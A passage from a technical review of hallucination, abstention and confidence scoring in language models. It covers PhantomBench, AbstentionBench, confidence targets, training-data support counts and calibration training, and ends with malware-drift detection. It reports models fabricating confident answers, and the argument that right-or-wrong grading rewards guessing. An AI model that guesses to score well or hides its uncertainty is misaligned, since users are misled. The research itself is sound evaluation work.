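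The newest models in the test, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, show the same pattern. On a subset of 1,060 invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave unsupported answers to 6.3% of existence questions, 14.1% of date questions, 27.1% of place questions and 41.6% of meaning questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash had lower rates on all but the existence questions, and its rate on meaning questions was 37.0%. PhantomBench did not test any proprietary models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it doesn't show how often the strongest current models abstain.

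Larger models did not consistently give fewer unsupported answers. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate of unsupported answers to place questions about invented names fell from 33% to 16% between the 1.7B and 14B models, then rose to 43% for the 32B model. Llama 3.3 70B defined 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for Llama 3.1 8B, though these models differ in version as well as size.

Specialist training also had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, gave unsupported answers to 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the original model. BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral, did worse than the original Mistral (76% compared with 67%), and the legal model SaulLM also did worse than its original (90% compared with 64%).

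### Invented, rare and common concepts

A model that always abstains would get a perfect result on invented concepts, so Jung and Gonen also asked about real ones. Common concepts appeared at least 500 times in Dolma and rare ones at most 15 times. The three models that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B and the two small Qwen models, also tended to abstain more on common ones, so their good results may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain.

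Jung and Gonen then compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question, and two kinds of concept (terms and names). The rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with those on rare concepts, but at only 0.306 with those on common concepts. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, mostly without assuming that the concept existed. When they abstained on common concepts, they more often assumed that the concept existed and said only that it had no particular date or place.

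They conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones, which are hard to test because reliable answers are scarce. The correlation supports this for comparisons between models or kinds of question. It doesn't show that the abstention rates are equal, or that a model abstains on the particular rare concepts it hasn't learned about. Abstaining is always right for an invented concept but can be wrong for a rare one, because the model may have learned a documented answer.

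### What an absent phrase can show

A phrase that is missing from Dolma may still exist elsewhere. In a check of 2,260 concepts, a model with web search flagged 104 (4.6%) as real, and 6.9% appeared in Dolma in a different wording. Removing either group changed no result by more than 1.7 percentage points.

Only one of the tested models, OLMo 7B, was trained on Dolma. For the others, a phrase's absence from Dolma is only indirect evidence that it was absent from their training data. Even OLMo's training text may cover something very close to the invented phrase. When asked about "deathinducing excitation", one model explained a real concept, "death-inducing signaling complex", without mentioning the substitution. This counts as an unsupported answer, although the training text may support every statement in it.

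Abstentions can contain false statements too. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 of them and found errors or made-up details in 11. For example, Mistral described the "Delta Air train crash" as not widely known, then gave the date and place of a similar accident that never happened.

Search tools also change the results. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chat applications often search the web before answering, and that finding nothing helps them abstain. Searching is less useful for rare concepts that return a few matches, and for users who can't allow searches for privacy or security reasons.

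PhantomBench records only whether a model abstained. It attaches no confidence score to the unsupported answers, so it can't show whether a score would have flagged them.

### Reasoning training and abstention

The reasoning models tested in PhantomBench, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did badly on most questions that presuppose that a concept exists. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, defined 55% of invented terms at its low reasoning setting and 41% at its medium setting. Jung and Gonen take this as a sign that longer reasoning does not itself cause more unsupported answers, but the comparison is unreliable because the model often ran out of tokens before answering at the medium setting. It finished only 24.5% of its responses to place questions about terms, and 43.9% of those were unsupported. If it had finished them all, the unsupported share could have been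 anywhere from 11% to 86%.

A better test compares a reasoning model with the model it was trained from. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 models and 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It compares two such pairs, a version of DeepSeek R1 with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. The decline also occurred in mathematics and science, which reasoning training emphasizes.

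Giving s1.1 more reasoning tokens made its answers to answerable questions more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning text often expressed uncertainty that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

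Model size had almost no effect on abstention among Llama models from 8B to 405B, but an instruction describing when to abstain helped both reasoning models and others. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the effects may differ in size today.

Many AbstentionBench questions do not test whether a model abstains when its training data lacks support for an answer. One cannot be answered because it asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The training text probably covers prednisone well. The benchmark's closest match to questions about invented concepts is its questions about events after the model's training ended. A model could have a high overall abstention rate and still do poorly on these.

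Kirichenko and colleagues also measured abstention in the model Tülu 3 across its stages of training. Learning from example answers and from human preferences mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced abstention.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers a possible explanation for this last result. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always at least as good. Of ten popular tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one could give partial credit. Developers who train models to do well on such tests will therefore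 tend to produce models that guess.

The paper proposes stating a confidence target *t* in each question and penalizing wrong answers accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with a 90% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6, and one with a 60% chance has an expected score of −0.6. This is Chow's rule for abstention in another form: the earlier example with a penalty of 0.1 for rejection corresponds to a target of 0.9.

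Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 40, and the second guesses and gets 4 of them right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right-or-wrong score | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstains when it doesn't know | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 64 | 28 | −44 |

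The usual grading ranks the model with 36 wrong answers higher. Kalai and Vempala's earlier result was about errors that arise when a model learns to imitate text, while this argument is about why later training fails to remove them. It identifies the incentives but doesn't show how much of the guessing they cause. The results from Tülu 3's last training stage are consistent with the argument, but they cover only one family of models, and Kirichenko and colleagues offer the explanation only as a hypothesis.

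A model can adapt to the target because the question states it, and for every target *t* the best policy is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. The paper calls this behavioral calibration and suggests checking it by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets. It leaves open whether existing models behave this way.

Confidence targets could also provide the score that PhantomBench lacks. A tester could ask each question at several targets and record the highest one at which the model still answers. A good model would stop answering at a low target if the concept is invented, but keep answering at high targets if it is well documented.

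### Reading confidence from a language model

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and asks it to choose one of ten bands, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). This works with any model, but the model generates its stated confidence like any other text, so the stated confidence may not match the probabilities behind the answer. A related method, P(True), asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability it assigns to a positive reply as the score.

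Other scores use the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its sequence probability is their product, 0.36. Longer answers tend to have lower products, so some testers use perplexity, which averages over the tokens. In this example, it is 1.41. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one step. It is 0 if one token is certain and 1.39 if four are equally likely.

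A token may have a low probability only because the same fact could be worded differently, as with "in 1990" and "during 1990". Claim-conditioned probability tries to correct for this by checking whether the alternative tokens would change the meaning. All these scores require access to the model's probabilities, which some providers don't give. Further training can also distort these probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

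A third approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. With five answers, it is 0 if all agree, 0.67 if they split three to two, and 1.61 if all differ.

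In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) needed only one extra answer to check for hallucination. They made an old GPT-3 model begin its second answer with "I am not sure but it could be" and checked whether the answer changed. On one set of real questions, 88% of the model's correct answers stayed the same, compared with 45% of its wrong ones.

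Finally, a tester with access to the model's internal numbers can score its representations, as in the image experiments. This can work before the model writes anything.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 scores on four tasks in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* A score that did well on one task often did badly on another. For a given model, the average correlation between the scores' rankings on different tasks was 0.09 to 0.13. Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst scores in 10 of 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that unsupported answers do not necessarily have unusual representations, because the model produces them in the same way as its other answers.

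### Testing scores on invented concepts

To find out whether a score flags unsupported answers, a tester can extend a test like PhantomBench:

1. Ask the same questions about common, rare and invented concepts of similar length and type.
2. Record a score for every response and set the abstentions aside.
3. Compute the OOD AUROC, with the answers about invented concepts as the OOD group.
4. Choose a threshold that accepts most correct answers about real concepts, and report how many answers about invented concepts pass it.

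Abstentions should be evaluated separately because a model can rightly be confident in one. One task in the study by Agnimo and colleagues used only invented concepts and tested whether uncertainty was higher when the model accepted the false premise than when it abstained. Claim-conditioned probability was among the better-performing scores. But a score could do well on this test by detecting the standard wording of a refusal, and the test includes no answers about real concepts for comparison.

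In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) tested stated confidence on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using questions that ranged from common facts to plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. Confidence was highest on the plausible inventions. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was between 0.28 and 0.36, so stated confidence tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Their summary that models are most confident "precisely when they are fabricating" is too strong, because even the reversed score would correctly rank only 64% to 72% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

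They also tested token entropy on 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, where it had an AUROC of 0.757. Without checking, the models responded correctly 75.8% of the time, counting abstention as correct on unanswerable questions. Checking the 10% of responses with the most suspicious entropy raised this to 81.7%. Choosing the 10% by response length raised it to 79.2%, and choosing at random would raise it to about 78%. Entropy failed on citations, where invented references had lower entropy than real ones because the models could easily produce a familiar format but had more trouble recalling real bibliographic details.

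Mason and Anand argue that a supervisor who sees only the text can't solve the problem in general. Suppose someone asks what a certain Dr. Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study, and the study exists in one possible world but not in another. A model that responds only to the question will behave identically in both worlds, so it must be wrong in one. This argument assumes that the model is the same in both worlds. But if the study existed, the training text might mention it, and training would then produce a different model. The argument is therefore strongest for facts that leave no trace in the training text.

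### Famous, obscure and invented athletes

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared several scores on four Polish language models, using the names of 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Each model answered "Who is this?" five times per name. The table gives the AUROC for separating famous athletes from the others.

| Model size | Semantic entropy, invented | First-token entropy, invented | Internal activity, invented | Semantic entropy, obscure |
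| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 4.5B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 7B | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 11B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The internal score measures whether the activity in one layer is concentrated in a few neurons or spread over many. Brzezinka reads it at the end of the question, before the model begins to answer. The table shows the result for the best layer, which favors this score because the layer was chosen and tested on the same names. When Brzezinka chose the layer on half the names and tested it on the other half, the AUROC was still 0.93 to 0.97. Name length alone gave 0.61 to 0.68, so the invented names also differed slightly in form. That can't explain the whole result, because the internal score separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well.

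The models' internal activity separates invented names from famous ones almost perfectly, but the models almost never used this information to abstain. Of 2,520 answers, two were refusals and one was hedged, although two thirds of the questions were about obscure or invented athletes. Measuring only abstention would therefore suggest that the models can't tell invented names from famous ones.

In all four models, sampled answers about invented athletes agreed with each other more than those about obscure real ones. In the 11B model, the average semantic entropy was 0.26 for famous athletes, 1.29 for obscure ones and 0.97 for invented ones. A model can apparently repeat the same invention across samples, so agreement is weak evidence that the training text supports an answer.

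The internal score has a different weakness. It is computed before the model answers, so it is the same whether the answer turns out to be true or false. The 1.5B model's internal score separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.95, yet under strict grading there was no famous athlete the model described correctly in all five attempts. It often identified the person and then added achievements that never happened. A high internal score can show that a name is familiar to the model, but the training text may still not support what the model says about it.

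## Comparing scores with what the training data contains

Some developers publish the text they trained their language models on. A tester can search that text for evidence about each answer and check whether confidence scores are higher for answers with more evidence. This is the most direct test of whether a score reflects support, but the result depends on what the tester counts as support.

### Three kinds of support

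Suppose a model answers that the poet Dante was born in Florence. The training text can support this answer in three ways:

- It contains the same words, such as "Dante was born in Florence".
- It states the same fact in other words, such as "Florence, the birthplace of the author of the *Divine Comedy*".
- It contains premises from which the fact follows. For example, one page says that Dante and a certain painter came from the same city, and another says that the painter came from Florence.

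Current tools are good at finding wording that a response shares with the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's response with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training text in about 4.5 seconds. It searches with infini-gram, whose index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it, so it can find a phrase without reading everything. OLMoTrace picks out long or unusual passages of the response that occur word for word in the training text and shows up to ten documents for each. Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents as evidence for the response or as its cause. For instance, a document may quote the same sentence to refute it.

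Exact matching also misses content that appears in another form. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because every new name interrupted the match. Paraphrasing a sentence has a similar effect.

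Researchers look for the same fact in other words by counting passages that mention both the subject and the answer. This is approximate because a passage can mention both without connecting them. None of the search tools discussed here can find premises that imply an answer.

### Counting word sequences

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether counts of word sequences can predict a model's errors. They used the 3- and 7-billion-parameter RedPajama models, whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are public. They counted how often sequences of up to five tokens from each question and answer occur in that text. The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, where the model answers factual questions from memory, and from CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer.

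On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the 7B model was more often right when the sequences in the question were common in the training data, but these counts predicted failures with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On CoQA, the question counts had no measurable relation to correctness. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens generally predicted errors better than the counts did.

Counts for the answers were harder to interpret. Up to a certain frequency, more common answers tended to be right, but very frequent answers were often wrong, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to memorized or stock phrases. A count of the answer alone also doesn't depend on the question, so "London" gets the same high count whether or not it answers what the user asked.

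They then trained small classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. The table gives the accuracy of three of them, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Questions | Token probability, one threshold | Token probability, decision tree | Decision tree with counts added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 76.2% ± 1.8 | 77.3% ± 2.6 | 78.1% ± 2.6 |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% ± 12.6 | 58.8% ± 7.6 | 72.7% ± 5.7 |
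| CoQA | 69.7% ± 1.2 | 71.2% ± 1.2 | 72.8% ± 1.0 |

Adding counts to the tree raised its accuracy by one or two points on TriviaQA and CoQA. The gain on NQ-Open looks much larger, but the error bars are wide, and a single threshold on token probability did better than the tree without counts. The NQ-Open accuracies are all multiples of 1/165, which suggests that each of the five runs had only 33 test answers. With more lenient grading, the error bars were narrower and counts raised the tree's accuracy from 50.1% to 61.0%, so counts probably do help.

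Some of that benefit may be unrelated to support. In one tree for NQ-Open, the counts isolated a group of 57 wrong outputs. In the examples shown from this group, the model had only repeated the label that introduces each question in the prompt, which a simple format check would also catch.

The study also shows that a phrase's absence from the training text proves little. In the NQ-Open questions, 44% of the five-token sequences never occur in that text, including ordinary ones such as "asked king to send him". PhantomBench's search for exact phrases has the same limitation.

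Zhang and colleagues compared both the counts and the token probabilities with correctness, but not with each other, so their results don't show whether token probabilities fall when the training text doesn't support the output.

### Counting pairs of names

An earlier study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), came closer to counting facts. It counted the training documents that mention both the main name in a question and the correct answer, using software that recognizes different names for the same person or thing. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about ten such documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

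To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Questions with few relevant documents did not seem to be harder in themselves, because people who could read background text were most accurate on them.

However, document counts overstate support. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. If every match independently had a 33% chance of containing the answer, the chance that no document contains it would be 67% with one match and 2% with ten, so low counts are much less reliable evidence of support than high ones.

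A high count can mislead when the model's answer is wrong, because the 33% applies to correct answers. Two names can occur together thousands of times without any document making the false claim. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers a theory of how frequent pairings in the training text can draw a model towards one answer when the prompt supports another. Kandpal and colleagues also excluded questions with no matching documents because they suspected errors in the name-matching software, so their results don't cover answers that have no support at all.

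*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extracts the claims from each sentence that a model writes. It then counts how often the two names in a claim occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the roughly 4 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo 2 models. If the count is zero, the system searches Wikipedia and has the model rewrite the sentence. In one example, a model named the wrong director for a film, but an uncertainty score based on the model's internal signals was low. The count flagged the error because the film and the named director never occurred together in the training text.

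QuCo-RAG raised the share of exactly correct answers by 5 to 12 percentage points over the best rival system on two sets of questions that require several facts. It's unclear how much of the gain came from the counts, because the systems also differed in other ways, such as how they searched for information.

Min and colleagues point out that a count of zero is a strong warning, but a positive count does not show that a claim is true. A count of zero can also be a false alarm. According to *Counting Clues* (2025), infini-gram can't search for two names more than 1,000 tokens apart and accepts at most four alternative spellings at a time. And if a model correctly combines facts from two different pages, the names in its conclusion may never occur together, even though those facts support it.

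Pair counts can also be useful for models whose training text is secret. Kandpal and colleagues counted pairs for TriviaQA questions in five large text collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between collections. A public collection can therefore show roughly how well documented a fact is, but it can't prove that the fact was missing from a particular model's training text.

### Tracing stated confidence to training documents

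Training-data attribution estimates which documents influenced an output. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, applied it to the confidence that models state in words. For each answer, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence value. They estimated each document's influence by checking whether training on it would change the model in a similar direction to training on the answer and its stated confidence.

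The documents about the topic had more influence in 44% of comparisons for OLMo 2 13B, 59% for OLMo 2 7B and 54% for the older OLMo 7B. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

The evidence for this is weak. Leaving the stated confidence out of the calculation hardly changed the results, so the method may not measure what specifically drives the stated confidence. Xia and colleagues searched the Dolma collection for pretraining documents, but Liu and colleagues and Min and colleagues both list a different collection as OLMo 2's pretraining text. The search also relied on shared words, so it could miss documents that state the same fact in different words.

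None of these studies measures directly whether a confidence score rises with support. A tester with an open model could do so as follows:

1. Record the model's answers and their confidence scores.
2. For each answer, find passages that mention both the subject and the model's answer, and check how many of them actually make the claim.
3. Group the answers by the number of passages that do.
4. Compare the average score across groups, separately for right and wrong answers.

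The last step separates support from correctness, as in the similar test for images. A popular misconception has much support in the training text, so a high score for it is an error if the score is meant to track truth, but not if it is meant to track support. Correct answers with no matching passage may be lucky guesses or sound inferences, and someone would have to read them to tell which.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

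Developers can also train a model to produce a confidence score. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) added a small number of trainable parameters to each of ten open models and trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the correct option. The questions covered general knowledge, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics left out of this training. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 after this training.

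Yax and colleagues then examined what the trained score was following. They compared it with accuracy and with output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favors one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − *H* / ln *M*

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ *p* ln *p*. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option is certain. The table shows three cases, each with four options.

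| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 for the right option, 0.01 for each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.97 for a wrong option, 0.01 for each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 for each option | 0.25 | 0 |

A score that follows consistency separates the last case from the first two, but it can't separate the first two from each other.

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the score followed accuracy. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, its correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from new topics, its correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The score was high for many medical questions on which the model consistently chose the same wrong option.

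For models trained on arithmetic, the score also switched from following accuracy to following consistency when they were tested on medicine or general knowledge. The farther a question was from the nearest training questions, the more the score followed consistency rather than accuracy. In the medical and general-knowledge experiments, the score followed consistency early in training. It later matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on new topics.

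This study measures a question's distance from the questions used to train the confidence score, not from the model's original training text. A question can therefore be far from the confidence-training questions even if thousands of pages in the original text answer it. Yax and colleagues did not search that text, so their study shows how a trained score generalizes but not whether it tracks how well the text supports an answer.

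### Errors that a model makes consistently

Consistency is useful because when a competent model strongly favors one answer, that answer is usually right. But a model can learn a false statement from its training text as firmly as a true one. It can also repeat a made-up answer, as the Polish models did when asked about invented athletes.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well scores detect self-consistent errors, defined as errors where 15 further answers to the same question all had the same meaning as the first. Semantic entropy, which compares repeated answers, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, because hardly any correct answer can show more agreement than an error repeated in every answer.

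Scores that don't compare repeated answers also did worse on self-consistent errors. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 for others. Larger models made fewer errors overall but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so these can make up a growing share of the remaining errors. In a small test of 100 questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), three additional answers all agreed with the first in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight.

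A second model can help detect errors because different models rarely make the same mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. When Tan and colleagues added a classifier based on a second model's internal activity, the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93. A second model can't help when both models have learned the same misconception.

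### Calibration that carries over to new questions

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) had more success with new kinds of questions. The researchers trained reasoning models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each model stated its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. Training rewarded the first value for matching the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the problem, and the second for matching whether that particular answer was correct.

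They then tested the second value on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The table compares each model before and after this training. Lower ECE and higher failure AUROC are better.

| Model and questions | Accuracy after training | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
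| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 |

On GPQA and TriviaQA, CALIBER had a lower ECE than every training method that asks for confidence only once, but at least one of those methods always had a higher AUROC. Training improved the 7B model's calibration on GPQA by bringing its confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but the confidence values separated right from wrong answers no better than before. After training, its confidence averaged 47% for right answers and 41% for wrong ones.

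SimpleQA comes closest of the three to testing missing knowledge, because the models answered about 95% of its questions wrongly. Even after training, the average confidence in wrong answers was 34% for the 7B model and 44% for the 30B model. Assigning 5% confidence to every answer would have been enough to bring the ECE close to zero.

These results are compatible with those of Yax and colleagues, because a score that follows consistency can still predict accuracy on new topics as long as the model is usually right when it strongly favors an answer. Finlay and colleagues measured how well confidence matched correctness, but didn't test whether the match came from confidence following consistency.

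The models in the two studies also had different information when they were scored. Yax and colleagues read the score before the model answered and allowed no reasoning, while CALIBER's second value comes after the model has reasoned and answered. For the 30B model, nearly all the useful information seems to have come from that later stage. Before reasoning, its average confidence on TriviaQA was 90% for questions it went on to answer correctly and 89% for the others. Afterwards, the averages were 80% and 53%. Reasoning can also reveal that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. When the 7B model was asked when a Colombian town was founded, its confidence started at 80%. It then wrote in its reasoning that it had no date for the town, and guessed 1730 with a confidence of 30%.

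To test whether CALIBER avoids the weakness that Yax and colleagues identified, a tester could ask each question many times and compare CALIBER's average confidence in right answers with its average confidence in wrong answers that stay the same every time. If the averages are similar, the score probably tracks consistency. If the average is clearly lower for the wrong answers, the model is using some other information about whether its answer is right.

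## Evidence from applications

Studies of real applications can reveal weaknesses that benchmarks miss. Benchmark designers choose which shifts to test, often one at a time, but in real use inputs change without anyone planning it, and several things can change at once. Some of these studies use natural shifts, such as apps from later years, while others simulate shifts by altering inputs or mixing datasets.

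### Transcend and ageing malware detectors

Malware authors keep changing their programs to escape detection, so a classifier trained on old apps gradually becomes outdated. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to recognize an ageing classifier well before its performance declines. Transcend takes the classifier's label and calculates a credibility score for it, which is a p-value based on comparing the new app with earlier apps of the same class. It rejects the label if the score is below a threshold, with separate thresholds for "malicious" and "benign".

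*Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats* (Jordaney, 2019) describes an experiment with Drebin, a support vector machine that classifies Android apps by features such as their permissions and the web addresses they contain. Jordaney trained it on apps from 2010 to 2012 and tested it on 9,000 apps, half of them malicious, from a separate collection covering 2010 to 2014. The two collections differed in more than age, so the shift between training and test data was partly artificial.

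| Labels | Before rejection | After rejection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware caught | 1,610 | 1,610 |
| Malware missed | 2,890 | 504 |
| Benign apps labelled correctly | 4,498 | 4,257 |
| Benign apps labelled malicious | 2 | 2 |

Transcend rejected 2,627 of the classifier's labels, 91% of which were wrong. The error rate among accepted labels fell from 32% to 8%. The share of malware caught rose from 36% to 76%, but only because the calculation no longer included 2,386 malicious apps that the classifier had missed. The classifier caught no additional malware, and someone would still have to examine the rejected apps.

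In a follow-up, Jordaney added the rejected apps to the training data with their correct labels. The retrained classifier detected 94% of the malware in another 9,000 apps from the newer collection. To find out whether the apps selected by credibility were especially useful for training, a tester would also have to retrain on the same number of randomly chosen apps.

Jordaney also compared credibility with probabilities calculated from the same support vector machine. In one comparison, the threshold for each score was its lower quartile among correctly labelled apps. About 170 of the 2,890 malicious apps that the classifier had missed passed each threshold. All 1,610 correct detections passed the credibility threshold, but nearly four fifths of them failed the probability threshold.

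Jordaney concludes that credibility identifies drift better than probability does, but the choice of thresholds may explain the difference. Both scores rise with an app's distance from the classifier's decision boundary, so they should rank apps with the same label in nearly the same order. A lower probability threshold for "malicious" might have identified drift as well as credibility did.

This experiment can't show whether Transcend gives an early warning, because the classifier was already missing 64% of the malware in the newer collection.

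In a second experiment, Jordaney simulated new-class shift by leaving one family of Windows malware, Tracur, out of the training data of a classifier that identifies malware families. Some of the classifier's probabilities for Tracur programs were above 0.5, but the p-values were all close to zero, so here they did show that no available label fitted.

### Four years of natural drift

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, point out that merging two collections had made drift easier to detect. They tested a faster version, Transcendent, on 259,235 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious. They used the 2014 apps to train Drebin and set the thresholds, then tested it on apps from each month of the next four years without retraining.

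Their main measure was F1 for malware. It combines precision *P*, the share of "malicious" labels that are right, with recall *R*, the share of malware caught:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The table gives F1 over the 48 test months. One version of Transcendent used a single calibration set, while the other used ten and decided by majority vote.

| Calibration sets | Score | All labels | Accepted labels | Rejected labels |
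| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Credibility | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0 |
| One | Probability | 0.405 | 0.388 | 0.426 |
| Ten | Credibility | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |
| Ten | Probability | 0.455 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

Rejecting labels by credibility removed mostly malware that the classifier had missed, while rejecting them by probability also removed many correct detections. Barbero and colleagues say that, with one calibration set, every rejected label would have been wrong. Those labels had an F1 of zero, but this doesn't prove the claim, because F1 doesn't count benign apps that the classifier labels correctly. In Jordaney's experiment, the rejected labels also had an F1 of zero, although 241 of them were correct.

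Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random in less than a year. With one calibration set, F1 on accepted labels stayed above 0.8 for two years. The rejection rate began near its calibrated level and rose each year, and the share of malware rejected tracked the classifier's decline. A rising rejection rate can therefore alert an operator who has no labels. But these results don't establish the 2017 paper's claim that the alert would come well before the decline.

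The extra rejections also cost money. Transcendent rejected an average of 26 apps a day, compared with the about 20 its calibration implied. This was still below the estimated 80 a day that an average company can label.

The quality of the comparison data also matters. DroidEvolver, another malware detector, calculates a score similar to credibility from a small store of earlier apps. In every test period, it rejected more correct labels than it accepted, perhaps because the store was too small to represent the whole population of apps.

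Probability thresholds worked much better on PDF files than on the Android apps. The PDF files were collected over five weeks, during which little changed. Credibility still did better than probability, with an F1 of up to 1.0 on accepted labels.

### Newer apps and monthly updates

Herzog and colleagues also tested credibility in their simulation of a scanner that sends about 400 apps a month to analysts. The simulation used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, again with natural drift. They updated each classifier every month with 400 newly labelled apps and measured its performance over 30 months.

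The next table covers Drebin and its neural-network version, DeepDrebin. It reports excess AURC, which measures how far a ranking falls short of a perfect one. Values are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Classifier and score | F1, all labels | F1, accepted labels | Excess AURC | Failure AUROC, first six months | Failure AUROC, last six months |
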